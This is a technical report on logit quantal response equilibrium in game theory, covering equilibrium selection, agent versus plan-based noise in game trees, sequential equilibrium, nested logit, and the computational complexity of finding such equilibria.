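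This difference matters in asymmetric games, where risk dominance needs a more general definition. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the strict equilibrium with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. In the following game, this product is 3 × 3 = 9 for (U, L) and 8 × 1 = 8 for (D, R).

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| U | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| D | 0, 0 | 8, 1 |

In the tracing procedure with an even prior, row starts with D and column with L. Row switches to U once L has a probability of at least 8/11, which happens at t = 5/11. Column would have switched to R at t = 1/2, but row switches first, so the procedure selects (U, L), the risk-dominant equilibrium.

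The logit path goes to (D, R). Against even play, row earns 2.5 more from D than from U, while column earns only 1 more from L than from R, so row moves away from even play faster. At λ ≈ 0.44, row plays U with probability 1/4 and column again plays L with probability 1/2. After that, both U and L become less likely. At any positive λ, column plays L with probability 1/2 only when row plays U with probability 1/4, and both occur together only at λ ≈ 0.44. The path cannot pass through the same point twice, so the probability of L stays below 1/2, and the only Nash equilibrium the path can reach is (D, R).

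Turocy's theorem is therefore false in general. Zhang traces the mistake to the proof, which assumes that each strategy in the risk-dominant equilibrium is the better reply to an evenly mixing opponent. This condition is sufficient for risk dominance but not necessary, since (U, L) is risk-dominant here even though U doesn't meet the condition. The theorem holds for symmetric games, and for any two-by-two coordination game in which both players' strategies meet the condition. Zhang and Hofbauer (2016) published the correction in *Quantal response methods for equilibrium selection in 2×2 coordination games*.

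### The scale of one player's payoffs

Suppose column's payoffs in this game are multiplied by four, so that column earns 12 at (U, L) and 4 at (D, R). Column's best replies do not change, so the Nash equilibria stay the same. Both products of losses rise by the same factor, so (U, L) is still risk-dominant, and the tracing procedure still selects it. But the principal branch now ends at (U, L) instead of (D, R). Against an opponent who plays both actions with equal probability, L is now worth 4 more than R to column, while D is worth only 2.5 more than U to row. Column therefore plays L often enough that row comes to prefer U.

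Multiplying both players' payoffs by four would only have changed the value of λ at each point on the curve. Changing only one player's payoff scale is equivalent to giving that player a different λ.

In standard utility theory, a player's payoffs represent preferences between gambles, and multiplying the payoffs by a positive number leaves those preferences unchanged. But the logit selection depends on how the players' payoff units compare, which their preferences don't determine. This is awkward for a theory of rational choice. A common scale is a more natural assumption when payoffs are in money and the players are drawn from one population, though it is still a substantive one.

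Zhang and Hofbauer studied a variant in which the bonus for randomising is the sum of the logarithms of a player's choice probabilities, instead of entropy. They found that the path in this variant leads to the equilibrium with the larger sum of square roots of deviation losses, so the selection can change when one player's payoffs are rescaled. In the original game the sums are √3 + √3 ≈ 3.46 for (U, L) and √8 + √1 ≈ 3.83 for (D, R), so the path leads to (D, R). After column's payoffs are quadrupled, the sums are 5.20 and 4.83, and the path leads to (U, L).

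The rule is exact only for that variant, but it approximates logit selection well. It predicts that the selected equilibrium changes when the column player's payoffs are multiplied by 2.24, and the logit path switches at about 2.26. Zhang's thesis compares six response functions, including logit, probit and one based on the heavy-tailed Cauchy distribution. For each function, a boundary separates the games in which it selects one equilibrium from those in which it selects the other, and the six boundaries nearly coincide.

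Friedman and Mauersberger (2022), in *Quantal Response Equilibrium with Symmetry*, ask which Nash equilibria are selected regardless of the exact form of the noise. They assume that both players respond in the same way, that only payoff differences count, that the names of strategies don't matter, and that raising a strategy's payoff raises its probability. For two-by-two coordination games, they work out every strategy profile that some such response function can produce. Under certain conditions on the payoffs, these profiles connect even play to only one Nash equilibrium, the risk-dominant one, so logit must select it. These conditions cannot cover the game with payoffs of 3, 3 and 8, 1, because its logit path leads to the equilibrium that is not risk-dominant.

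### Games with more strategies

Much less is known about larger games. Friedman and Mauersberger extend their restrictions on play to any number of strategies, but prove only that these restrictions are necessary. Zhang gives a sufficient condition for selection in symmetric two-player coordination games. The path leads to a strategy if that strategy is the unique best reply whenever the opponent plays it more often than any other, even if only slightly.

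A weaker requirement, which many other theories of equilibrium selection accept as sufficient, is that the strategy be the unique best reply to any opponent who plays it at least half the time. This isn't enough for logit. In a symmetric example of Zhang's, a player's payoffs are:

| Own strategy | Opponent plays A | Opponent plays B | Opponent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
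| C | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A is the best reply to an opponent who plays A at least half the time, and C is the best reply to uniform play. The path Zhang computed with Gambit ended at B. The probability of C rises first, and B does better than A against an opponent who plays C more often. Once the probability of A is small, B also does better than C against any opponent who plays B more than a third of the time.

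### Copies of a strategy

In the stag hunt, the path leads to hare because it starts at p = 1/2, and it starts there because the game lists two strategies. Suppose that the hunters can choose stag under four different names, with identical payoffs. Uniform play now gives each name a fifth, so the total probability of stag starts at 4/5. If p is still the probability of hare, the equilibrium condition becomes

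ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(4p − 1) − ln 4.

At p = 1/5, stag is worth 0.2 more than hare. As λ rises, p falls, and the path ends with both hunters choosing stag. The path cannot cross p = 1/4, because the two sides of the condition would be −ln 3 and −ln 4 there, which are not equal. With only two names for stag, the path would still end at hare. With three, stag and hare tie exactly, and p = 1/4 solves the condition at every λ.

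The hunters have the same options with the same consequences, and only the description has changed. The predictions of a theory of rational play are normally expected not to depend on the description, so this is a serious objection to treating the logit path as such a theory.

The copied strategy need not be part of the equilibrium in question. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) gives an example in which two players try to coordinate on a high or a low payoff, and one also has an outside option. Listing the outside option twice, under different names, changes the logit selection from the high equilibrium to the low one. The paper argues that any solution concept that varies smoothly with payoffs is subject to such effects.

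Zhang proves the stronger result that, in symmetric two-player games, adding one suitably chosen strictly dominated strategy can make the path lead to any strict symmetric equilibrium. For example, suppose strategy A yields 5 against A and 2 against B, while B yields 1 against A and 4 against B. The path leads to A. Now add C, which yields 0 against A, 2 against B and 6 against C, and let A yield 0 and B yield 7 against C. C is always worse than B, so no rational player would choose it. But the path starts at uniform play, which includes C a third of the time. This makes B the best reply at the start, and the path now leads to B.

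Changing the starting point can remove the effect of exact copies. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) replaces ordinary entropy with "affinity entropy", which treats a group of identical strategies as one. Affinity entropy is highest when every group has the same total probability, however that probability is divided within the group. In the stag hunt, the four versions of stag would then share a probability of 1/2, and hare would again be the better reply at the start. This doesn't address Zhang's result, because a dominated strategy like C is not a copy of another strategy.

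### A description of behaviour

The usual defence is that the path is meant to describe people who begin with little idea of what each strategy is worth and make fewer mistakes as they learn, rather than to prescribe what rational players should do. Zhang notes that estimates of λ usually rise during an experiment, as this account predicts. On this reading, it is not a serious problem that dominated strategies affect the outcome. Zhang cites experiments from 1990 by Cooper and colleagues in which dominated strategies influenced which equilibrium people reached, although they were never part of it. Dependence on one player's payoff scale is also reasonable if people respond more reliably when more is at stake.

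The defence is strongest at low λ. In the stag hunt, every logit QRE below λ ≈ 3.59 is on the principal branch, so noisy players have no equilibrium off that branch to reach. But the defence makes the list of strategies an empirical matter. Anyone using the model to predict behaviour has to know whether people see four ways of hunting stag or one, which cannot be determined from the payoffs alone.

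The axioms of Sandomirskiy and colleagues offer some support for treating logit as more than a description. But they apply to predictions at a fixed λ, and at λ = 4 in the stag hunt they allow both the logit QRE near hare and the two on the other curve. Choosing among them by following the path from λ = 0 requires a further assumption about how players got there.

Learning may also stop before the path ends. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, considers players who repeatedly adjust their play towards the logit response. In some games, this adjustment becomes unstable when choices are too accurate. Compte treats the highest λ up to which it remains stable as a barrier to learning, and predicts the logit QRE at that λ.

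Even where the whole path can be followed, play at its end may be very different from play along the way. Zhang applies the model to a game in which one player decides whether to help a second, who can punish a refusal. Helping and punishing each lower the acting player's payoff by 1. If punishment lowers its target's payoff by 4, the path ends with no help and no punishment, but for λ between about 1.5 and 2 the first player helps roughly 70 per cent of the time.

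## Two definitions of noisy choice in games with several moves

In a game written as a table, each player chooses once, so noise can enter only at that choice. In a game tree a player may move several times, so a modeller has to decide whether the player errs once, when choosing a complete plan, or separately at every move. Each assumption gives a logit QRE. These equilibria can differ at every λ and can lead to different Nash equilibria.

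### Noise over complete plans

One definition converts the tree into a table and applies the logit rule there. The table is normally the reduced normal form, in which a plan names an action only at information sets that the player's own earlier moves leave reachable, as Hou and colleagues define it. In matching pennies with the option of staying out, row then has three plans ("Out", "In, U" and "In, D") instead of four. Player i chooses plan s with probability

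σᵢ(s) = exp(λuᵢ(s)) / Σₜ exp(λuᵢ(t)),

where uᵢ(s) is the plan's expected payoff against the others' actual strategies and the sum runs over all of the player's plans. The player makes a single noisy choice before the game begins and then carries out the chosen plan without error.

### Noise at each move

McKelvey and Palfrey (1998), in *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games*, proposed agent QRE instead. The name comes from the agent normal form, an idea of Kuhn and Selten that gives every information set its own player, called an agent (*The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium*, 2014). Agents who act for the same player share that player's payoffs. In the logit version, the player who moves at information set I takes action a with probability

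β(a | I) = exp(λv(a, I)) / Σ_b exp(λv(b, I)),

where v(a, I) is the expected payoff from a once play has reached I. This expectation uses the probabilities with which everyone will act afterwards, including the player who is now choosing. Players therefore allow for their own later mistakes as well as other people's.

If players see every earlier move, the equilibrium is easy to compute by working backward from the end of the tree, as Goeree and colleagues describe. The last player knows the payoff from each action, so the logit rule gives that player's probabilities. Those probabilities determine the previous player's expected payoff from each action, and so on back to the start. Pham and colleagues use the same formula in their traffic model, with the state of the traffic in place of an information set.

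### A choice that changes nothing

Suppose a single player can take Out, which pays 1, or In, and after In must pick a or b, each of which also pays 1. QRE on the reduced normal form compares three plans, "Out", "In, a" and "In, b". They all earn 1, so each has probability 1/3, however high the rationality parameter λ is. Under agent QRE, In is worth 1 whichever action follows, so Out has probability 1/2, again at every λ.

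Now let b pay 0 instead of 1. At λ = 1, noise over plans gives Out a probability of e/(2e + 1), or 0.42. Under agent QRE the player would choose a after In only 73 per cent of the time, so In is worth 0.73 and Out has a probability of 0.57. (The full normal form, which lists Out twice, gives 0.59.)

The two definitions differ by an entropy term. With noise over plans, the odds of In against Out are the sum of exp(λu) over the plans that begin with In, divided by exp(λu) for Out. The logarithm of that sum, divided by λ, is the average payoff after In plus 1/λ times the entropy of the choice between a and b. Agent QRE uses only the average payoff. When a and b both pay 1, the entropy is log 2, so noise over plans makes the odds of In 2 to 1.

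Adding a bad option after In therefore has opposite effects on the probability of In under the two definitions. If a were the only action after In, both would give In a probability of 1/2. Adding b, which pays nothing, raises that to 0.58 with noise over plans, because one more plan now starts with In. It lowers it to 0.43 under agent QRE, because the player might take b by mistake.

Which definition is more sensible depends on what the noise represents. If the shocks are errors, they add nothing to the player's payoff, so In should be valued at its average payoff without them. If the shocks are temporary changes in taste, a player who will later choose between a and b can expect to get the better of two random draws. With Gumbel shocks, the average gain from this is (log 2)/λ when a and b have equal payoffs.

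### An empty threat

The choice of definition can also determine which Nash equilibrium the principal branch reaches. Suppose a firm is deciding whether to enter a market. If it stays out, it earns 0 and the incumbent earns 2. If it enters, the incumbent can accommodate, and both earn 1, or fight, and the incumbent earns 0 while the entrant loses 4. Entry followed by accommodation is a Nash equilibrium. Staying out is also a Nash equilibrium if the incumbent would fight with probability at least 1/5. But the threat to fight is not credible, because an incumbent who faced an entrant would earn more by accommodating.

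Let p be the probability of entry and q the probability that the incumbent accommodates. Entering is worth 5q − 4 more to the entrant than staying out. With noise over plans, the incumbent's plan matters only if entry occurs, so accommodating is worth just p more than fighting:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = λ(5q − 4) and ln(q/(1 − q)) = λp.

Under agent QRE, the incumbent compares payoffs of 1 and 0 after seeing the entrant come in, so the equation for q has λ on the right instead of λp. The table shows the principal branch in each case.

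| λ | Plans: entry | Plans: accommodation | Agent QRE: entry | Agent QRE: accommodation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.23 | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

With noise over plans, the entrant soon almost stops entering, so the incumbent rarely has to act on its plan and barely distinguishes a good plan from a bad one. The branch ends with the entrant staying out and the incumbent planning to fight half the time. To end anywhere else, the branch would first have to pass a point where λp = 1/2, which is impossible. The incumbent would accommodate with probability 0.62 there, so the entrant would lose 0.89 on average by entering, and λp could then be at most 0.31 at any λ. This does not happen in agent QRE, where entry becomes worthwhile once λ passes log 4, or about 1.39.

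The two definitions give different figures here only because of the condition "once play has reached I" in the definition of agent QRE. If the incumbent had to commit to a response before learning whether the entrant had come in, each player would have one information set, and agent QRE would give the same figures as noise over plans. Experimenters can likewise have subjects act when their turn comes, or use the strategy method, which asks them beforehand what they would do at every point. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (2025) finds that agent QRE predicts different play under the two procedures in centipede games, in which two players take turns choosing whether to end the game or pass. The last move in the paper's six-stage games is very unlikely to arise, so a mistake there only slightly lowers the expected payoff of someone who decides in advance.

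### Equivalent trees

An analyst could also draw the Out/In game as one move with three options, Out, a and b. The available plans and their payoffs would stay the same, but agent QRE would give Out a probability of 1/3 instead of 1/2. Noise over plans gives 1/3 for both trees, since they have the same reduced normal form.

Many game theorists hold that strategically equivalent trees should be played alike, a principle they call invariance. A rational player can think through every contingency before the game starts, so splitting one decision into two steps gives that player nothing new to consider. A more practical argument is that real situations seldom come with a tree, so an analyst can get 1/3 or 1/2 by drawing it differently, and the facts may not show which drawing is right. Work on refining Nash equilibrium often makes invariance an axiom. *Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025),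 for example, requires that the solutions of a game stay the same when someone adds strategically irrelevant players or weakly dominated strategies.

McKelvey and Palfrey accepted the conflict with invariance and treated it as a prediction, which they tested against experiments on equivalent trees. Their position is reasonable for a theory of mistakes, because if people err when they act, a player who decides in two steps has two chances to err. Players are also unlikely to draw up a complete plan in any game of moderate size.

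Noise over plans is only partly invariant. It treats trees with the same reduced normal form alike, but the prediction still depends on how many plans the table lists, as it did in the stag hunt. Merging "In, a" and "In, b" into one plan would raise the probability of Out to 1/2, but if b paid a hundredth of a cent less than a, the two plans would be distinct again and the probability would fall back to about 1/3. Agent QRE's prediction similarly changes when an option is copied at a single information set. It also depends on the order of moves, but there is often good evidence about that order.

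### Sequential equilibrium

The Nash equilibrium with the empty threat survives because Nash's condition doesn't restrict play at positions that nobody reaches. If players see all earlier moves, it is enough to require that each would act optimally from every position onwards. With hidden moves, what is optimal depends on which position in the information set the player is likely to be at. David Kreps and Robert Wilson therefore defined sequential equilibrium in 1982 as a strategy profile together with beliefs, as Cao and Dang (2025), in *A Characterization of Sequential Equilibrium through ε-Perfect γ-Sequential Equilibrium*, explain. A belief assigns probabilities to the positions in an information set. Two conditions must hold:

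- At every information set, reached or not, no player can gain by changing strategy, given the beliefs and the others' strategies.
- The strategies and beliefs are together the limit of a sequence in which every action has positive probability and the beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule.

Bayes' rule divides the probability of reaching a position by the probability of reaching its information set. At an information set that nobody reaches, this is zero divided by zero, so the second condition, consistency, requires the equilibrium to be the limit of a sequence of strategies that reach every position. The definition gives no method for finding a suitable sequence. Cao and Dang collect criticisms of it from Kreps himself, who suspected that it hid many problems, and from a leading textbook that considers it opaque.

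Agent QRE supplies such a sequence. Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, states that the limit of any convergent sequence of agent QREs is a sequential equilibrium, and builds an algorithm on this result. The result requires λ to go to infinity along the sequence. At finite λ the logit rule gives every action positive probability, so players reach every information set with positive probability and Bayes' rule determines every belief. Because these beliefs are probabilities, they have a convergent subsequence, and its limit is consistent by construction.

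The last step is to check that players act optimally. Payoffs conditional on reaching an information set change continuously with beliefs and strategies, so the proof that limits of logit QREs are Nash equilibria applies at each information set separately. Hence no player can gain by changing their action at a single information set. With perfect recall and consistent beliefs, this implies that no player can gain by changing actions at several information sets at once.

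This step fails when the noise is over plans, because the payoff difference between two actions is then multiplied by the probability of reaching the information set. That probability may shrink to zero faster than λ grows, as it did for the incumbent.

The theorem doesn't rule out limits in which a player uses a weakly dominated strategy. In the earlier game where row ends up playing such a strategy, D, half the time, agent QRE makes D rare only if row moves after seeing R. If both players move simultaneously, each has one information set, so agent QRE coincides with ordinary logit QRE and D keeps its probability of 1/2. The limit is a sequential equilibrium because row is certain in the limit that column plays L.

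A game can have many sequential equilibria, and different sequences of agent QREs may converge to different ones. McKelvey and Palfrey also claim that logit agent QRE selects a unique sequential equilibrium in generic games, meaning for almost all payoffs on a given tree. The selection again follows the principal branch, which now starts with every player choosing evenly among the actions at each information set. In the Out/In game, this starting point gives Out a probability of 1/2, instead of the 1/3 it gets from an even choice among plans. The two versions may therefore select different equilibria even where both limits are sequential equilibria.

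### Beliefs after an unexpected move

Consistency is a weak restriction on beliefs, because the mistakes in the sequence can occur in almost any proportion. Suppose a firm earns 2 by staying out of a market, 1 by entering with preparation and 0 by entering without it. The incumbent sees only that the firm has entered, and prefers to accommodate a prepared entrant and fight an unprepared one. A rational firm stays out. The incumbent may then believe anything about an entrant, so accommodating and fighting are each part of some sequential equilibrium.

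In an agent QRE, prepared entry is e^λ times as likely as unprepared entry. At λ = 5 the firm enters only 0.7 per cent of the time, but 99.3 per cent of entrants are prepared. In the limit the incumbent is certain that an entrant is prepared, and so accommodates. The probability of reaching a position by mistake along a given route falls roughly like exp(−λc), where c is the total payoff that players give up along that route. In the limit, players therefore believe that the position was reached by the route with the smallest c. If different players make the mistakes, comparing routes requires putting their payoffs on one scale, which is again a substantive assumption.

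Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010), in *On the beliefs off the path*, studied this effect in a sequential game in which players have private information about their preferences. The game has several perfect equilibria, which must meet stricter conditions than Nash equilibria, but only one limiting logit equilibrium. Level-k reasoning, in which a level-0 player follows some simple rule and each higher level gives a best reply to the level below, leads to the same equilibrium. The two theories predict different play before players reach that equilibrium, so data from people who are still learning can tell them apart.

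The evidence from those data is unsettled. In the 2010 working paper, subjects approached equilibrium along the quantal response path when their environment stayed fairly constant, but level-k reasoning tended to dominate when they also met new environments. The journal version (Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo, 2014) reports that subjects take the level-k path, and estimates that play settles into a mixture of 43 per cent equilibrium behaviour, 38 per cent level 2, 17 per cent level 1 and 3 per cent level 0. A unique limit therefore helps predict where people are heading, but it gives little support to the logit account of the path they take.

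Both versions of logit QRE also assume that a mistake reveals nothing about the person who made it. *Off-Path Beliefs* (Gonçalves, Kneeland and Ziegler, 2026) tests this with choices simple enough that mistakes are obvious. Participants first chose between two pairs of money amounts and then took one amount from the pair they had chosen. Picking the pair with the smaller maximum is a mistake, as is taking the smaller amount. If everyone has the same λ, noise over plans and agent QRE both imply that the odds of taking the larger amount in a pair depend only on the difference between the two amounts, not on whether choosing that pair was a mistake.

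In the experiment, later choices did depend on earlier ones. Participants chose the wrong pair 5.7 per cent of the time, and those who did were more than 10 percentage points more likely to then take the smaller amount. Gonçalves and colleagues attribute this to some participants being more careless than others, and so more likely to err at each choice. A logit model with a separate error rate for each participant predicts the same pattern. An observer who knew that people differ in this way would lower their estimate of a player's λ after an odd move, which players in agent QRE never do.

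Real observers infer less from a first mistake than they should. A separate group of participants predicted the choices and used only about a ninth of the information in a first mistake. More than one in eight of them assigned zero probability to a first mistake and expected no extra errors after one. These people reason much as sequential equilibrium supposes, treating an unexpected move as an accident that doesn't help predict later moves.

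### Rare decisions and nested logit

Noise over plans has a worse problem when the game includes a chance move. In a modified Out/In game, a player who chooses In draws one of ten cards, looks at it and then picks a or b, and every outcome still pays 1. A plan must now specify a or b for each card, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 plans begin with In and one begins with Out. The player therefore chooses Out with probability 1/1,025, although every plan pays the same. Agent QRE still gives Out a probability of 1/2. Even if the noise represents passing tastes, Out should have a probability of 1/3, because the player will face only one of the ten choices between a and b.

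A player who chooses among whole plans also makes more mistakes with rare cards. If a pays 1 and b pays 0, but the card is so rare that the choice changes a plan's expected payoff by only 0.1, then at λ = 5 the player picks a with odds of exp(0.5) to 1, or 62 per cent of the time. Under agent QRE, the player chooses after seeing the card, so the payoff difference is 1 and the player picks a 99.3 per cent of the time.

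Ling, Fang and Kolter (2019), in *Large Scale Learning of Agent Rationality in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, cite pathological behaviour in one-player settings as a reason to modify logit QRE. They use a standard example from transport research to show how the logit rule mishandles duplicate options. Under the logit rule, a commuter who likes a car, a red bus and a blue bus equally well takes the car a third of the time. The commuter should take it half the time, because the colour of a bus shouldn't matter.

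Their remedy is nested logit, which groups similar options and gives each group its own noise. In the original Out/In game without cards, let the choice between Out and In have noise 1 and the choice between a and b have noise μ. In is then worth

μ log(exp(1/μ) + exp(1/μ)) = 1 + μ log 2,

and the player takes Out with probability 1/(1 + 2^μ). At μ = 1 this is 1/3, as with noise over plans. As μ goes to zero it rises to 1/2, because a and b count as a single option.

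Ling and colleagues extend this to two-player zero-sum games. Each information set I has its own noise μ_I and a value

z(I) = μ_I log Σ exp(r(a)/μ_I),

where r(a) is the payoff from action a plus the values of all the player's information sets that could come next. The payoffs already include the probability that chance and the opponent let play get that far. The player takes each action with probability proportional to exp(r(a)/μ_I), and the equilibrium is unique. If every μ_I equals 1/λ, the result is logit QRE over plans in the reduced normal form, an equivalence that *What game are we playing?* (2018) uses to avoid listing the plans.

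Nested logit differs from agent QRE even with a separate noise level for each move. In a one-player game, adding an option after In always makes In more attractive under nested logit, however bad the option is, but can make In less attractive under agent QRE.

Ling and colleagues fitted the one-player version to people playing a game with four face-down cards, each worth between 1 and 10, in two rows. Players won 60 points for picking the row with the larger sum and lost 50 for picking the other, and they could pay to turn over cards before guessing. The estimated noise fell about tenfold from each stage to the next, which Ling and colleagues expected because each new card can have ten values. The model scales payoffs down by the probability of the particular sequence of cards turned over, which also falls about tenfold with each card. The fall in noise therefore means that people responded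 about equally strongly to the unscaled payoffs at each stage, as agent QRE assumes. The model fit much better than random guessing, but Ling and colleagues did not compare its fit with agent QRE's.

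## Complexity results on computing the equilibria

There are two separate obstacles to computing a logit QRE. The first is the growth in the number of plans. In the Out/In game, 1,024 plans begin with In when there are ten cards, and more than a billion do when there are thirty. The second is the search for a fixed point, which can remain hard even when the game has a short description.

### The number of plans

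Suppose a player draws one of thirty cards, looks at it, and picks a or b. The player has 2³⁰ plans, and the reduced normal form has just as many, because the player's own moves never rule out a card. If an opponent draws from a separate deck of thirty and also picks one of two actions, the payoff table has more than 10¹⁸ cells. The game tree has only 3,600 endings, one for each combination of the 900 pairs of cards and four pairs of actions.

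The player moves only once in any play of this game, so there are 61 sequences of the player's own moves, 60 with one move and the empty sequence. The sequence form, explained in the next section, uses these sequences instead of the plans.

How fast the number of plans grows depends on how the information sets are arranged. If the thirty decisions came one after another and the player could end the game at each, the reduced normal form would have 31 plans. But *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* notes that even reduced forms grow exponentially in general, and Hou and colleagues give this growth as their reason for not computing their modified logit equilibrium directly from the plans.

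Agent QRE avoids the problem because it needs only one probability for each two-action information set, or thirty in the card example. Those probabilities must still form a fixed point.

### Why finding a fixed point is hard

Computer scientists usually call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size (polynomial time). No known method efficiently finds a Nash equilibrium in every game. The usual way to show that a problem is hard is to prove it NP-complete, which means that an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. This doesn't work for Nash equilibrium. *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) explains that NP-complete problems seem to owe much of their difficulty to the possibility that no solution exists, whereas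 a Nash equilibrium always exists.

The class PPAD fits better. Imagine a set of positions, each labelled with a string of 100 bits. Given any position, short calculations find the next and previous positions on its line, if they exist. Lines never merge or branch. We know the start of one line, which has a next position but no previous one. The set is finite and the line can't loop back, so it must have another end. The task is to find that end or the end of any other line. Walking along the line works, but there are about 10³⁰ positions, and at a billion steps a second the walk could take 40 trillion years.

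PPAD is the class of problems that can be reduced efficiently to End-of-the-Line, which gives one end of a path in a finite directed graph made up of paths and cycles and asks for another end. Another end must exist because the path has to stop somewhere, and this closely resembles the argument that the principal branch must reach a Nash equilibrium.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a three-player game is PPAD-complete, so an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in PPAD. They reduced the problem of finding a fixed point of a function from a cube to itself to that of finding an equilibrium of a game. In this game, three players' probabilities represent a point in the cube, and other players act as the gates of a circuit that computes the function. The payoffs reward the three players for moving to wherever the function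 sends their point, so the game can be in equilibrium only at a fixed point. They then reduced this game with many players to one with three. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng soon extended the result to two-player games.

Tracing the principal branch to its end yields a Nash equilibrium in almost every game, so a method that did this efficiently for all games would solve a PPAD-complete problem. The problem remains hard even if the method stops early or rounds its answer. *Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (2023) states that in two-player games with n strategies each and payoffs between 0 and 1, it is PPAD-hard to find a profile in which nobody can gain more than 1/n by changing strategy, or more than 1/n^c for any fixed c > 0.

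Finding a Nash equilibrium is also PPAD-complete for two-player extensive-form games with perfect recall. The equivalent payoff table can be exponentially larger than the game tree, but the sequence form avoids this growth and keeps the problem in PPAD.

### How the difficulty depends on λ

These theorems about Nash equilibrium also apply to logit QRE when λ is large. By the (log n)/λ bound, no player can gain more than 1/n by deviating at λ = n log n, so computing a logit QRE at that λ is PPAD-hard. For n = 100 strategies, this λ is about 461.

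A computer can only approximate the probabilities in a logit QRE, so a precise complexity result needs a definition of an approximate logit QRE. *Smooth Nash Equilibria* (2023) remarks that quantal response equilibria don't appear to have a natural definition of approximation. One workable definition is a profile that the logit rule changes by no more than a small tolerance. Finding such a profile is in PPAD, because finding an approximate fixed point of a continuous function is one of the original problems in that class. The problem is PPAD-complete if λ may grow as a power of n and the tolerance shrinks fast enough.

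*Complexity and Algorithms for Exploiting Quantal Opponents in Large Two-Player Games* (Milec, Černý and colleagues, 2020) proves that finding an equilibrium between one logit player and one fully rational player is PPAD-hard. The proof makes λ large enough for the logit player's losses to be negligible, and the same argument works when both players are noisy. The paper's description of finding a quantal response equilibrium as "computationally tractable" is therefore too strong outside special cases.

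Computing a logit QRE appears to be hard even at a much smaller λ. In the 2000s Lipton, Markakis and Mehta found an algorithm for approximate Nash equilibrium that takes roughly n^(log n) steps when the permitted gain is a fixed constant. This is slower than any polynomial but far faster than exponential. Aviad Rubinstein later showed that, for a small enough constant gain γ, no polynomial-time algorithm exists if following lines takes close to exponential time. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) states his theorem precisely. A logit QRE at λ = (log n)/γ is a γ-approximate Nash equilibrium, so under the same assumption it can't be computed in polynomial time. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (Golowich, 2026) shows that the older algorithm remains close to optimal as the permitted gain shrinks,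 though this also requires a second unproved conjecture.

Computing a logit equilibrium is easy when λ is small. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the logit response changes by at most λ/2 times as much as the payoffs do. When λ is small enough, applying the logit response to any two strategy profiles therefore brings them closer together, and repeating it converges to the only equilibrium. The paper applies this to two-player zero-sum games, but the calculation doesn't depend on the payoffs summing to zero.

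In the matching pennies game of the opening section, for example, row's reply p changes by at most 5λ/4 times any change in q, and column's reply q changes by at most λ/2 times any change in p. A full round of replies therefore multiplies any error by at most 5λ²/8, which is less than 1 when λ is below about 1.26. At λ = 1, each round removes at least 37 per cent of the remaining error, so thirty rounds give about six correct decimal places. At λ = 2, the bound no longer guarantees convergence, and the method does not converge.

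This easy range is far from Nash equilibrium. With payoffs between 0 and 1 and λ = 2, a player chooses the best strategy at most 7.4 times as often as the worst. A player with 100 strategies therefore plays the best one at most 7 per cent of the time. Neither the contraction argument nor Rubinstein's theorem covers values of λ between a constant of about 2 and one proportional to log n.

Equilibria can be hard to find even under a weak standard of rationality. *The Computational Intractability of Not Worst Responding* (Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) studies profiles of pure actions in which no player chooses their worst reply, and shows that finding one is NP-hard in games whose payoffs are given by circuits. This result does not apply to logit players, because they randomise. At λ = 0, uniform play is an equilibrium of any game, so no search is necessary.

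### Two-player zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, logit QRE is tractable at high λ as well. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) writes it as the solution of a single problem,

max over x, min over y: Σ x(a)y(b)u(a, b) + H(x)/λ − H(y)/λ,

where x and y are the two players' mixed strategies, u(a, b) is what the first player wins from the second, and H is entropy. The expression is strictly concave in x and strictly convex in y.

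The maximisation over x can be done by hand. For a given y, let u(a) be the expected payoff from strategy a. The maximum of expected payoff plus H(x)/λ is then

(1/λ) log Σ exp(λu(a)).

The last step is to minimise this quantity minus H(y)/λ over y. The function being minimised is convex and has a single minimum, so a descent algorithm cannot get stuck elsewhere. For example, if the column player in matching pennies loses whatever row wins, then at λ = 1 the minimum is at q ≈ 0.19, and row's logit reply is p ≈ 0.49.

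*Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization* (2021) uses an efficient solver for this problem to find approximate Nash equilibria. Later sections of this report cover learning algorithms that exploit the same structure. The argument extends to zero-sum extensive-form games with noise over plans if the computation uses the sequence form. It doesn't cover agent QRE, because players there leave the entropy of their own later choices out of their payoffs. But if players see every earlier move, working backward through the tree finds the agent QRE directly.

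Outside two-player zero-sum games, there is generally no single function to minimise. Three-player zero-sum games are no easier than general two-player games, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum when we add a third player who has no choices and whose payoff is minus the sum of the other two.

### The equilibrium at the end of a particular path

PPAD-hardness is about the problem of finding any one Nash equilibrium. Computing the logit selection requires finding the specific equilibrium at the end of the principal branch, and finding the end of a specified path can be much harder.

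In the problem of lines and positions, this means finding the other end of the line that begins at the known start. It is easy to check that a line ends at a proposed position, but hard to check that it is the right line without walking along it. Papadimitriou showed in 1994 that this version is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes, and it includes all of NP. Walking along a line takes little memory because the computer has to remember only its current position.

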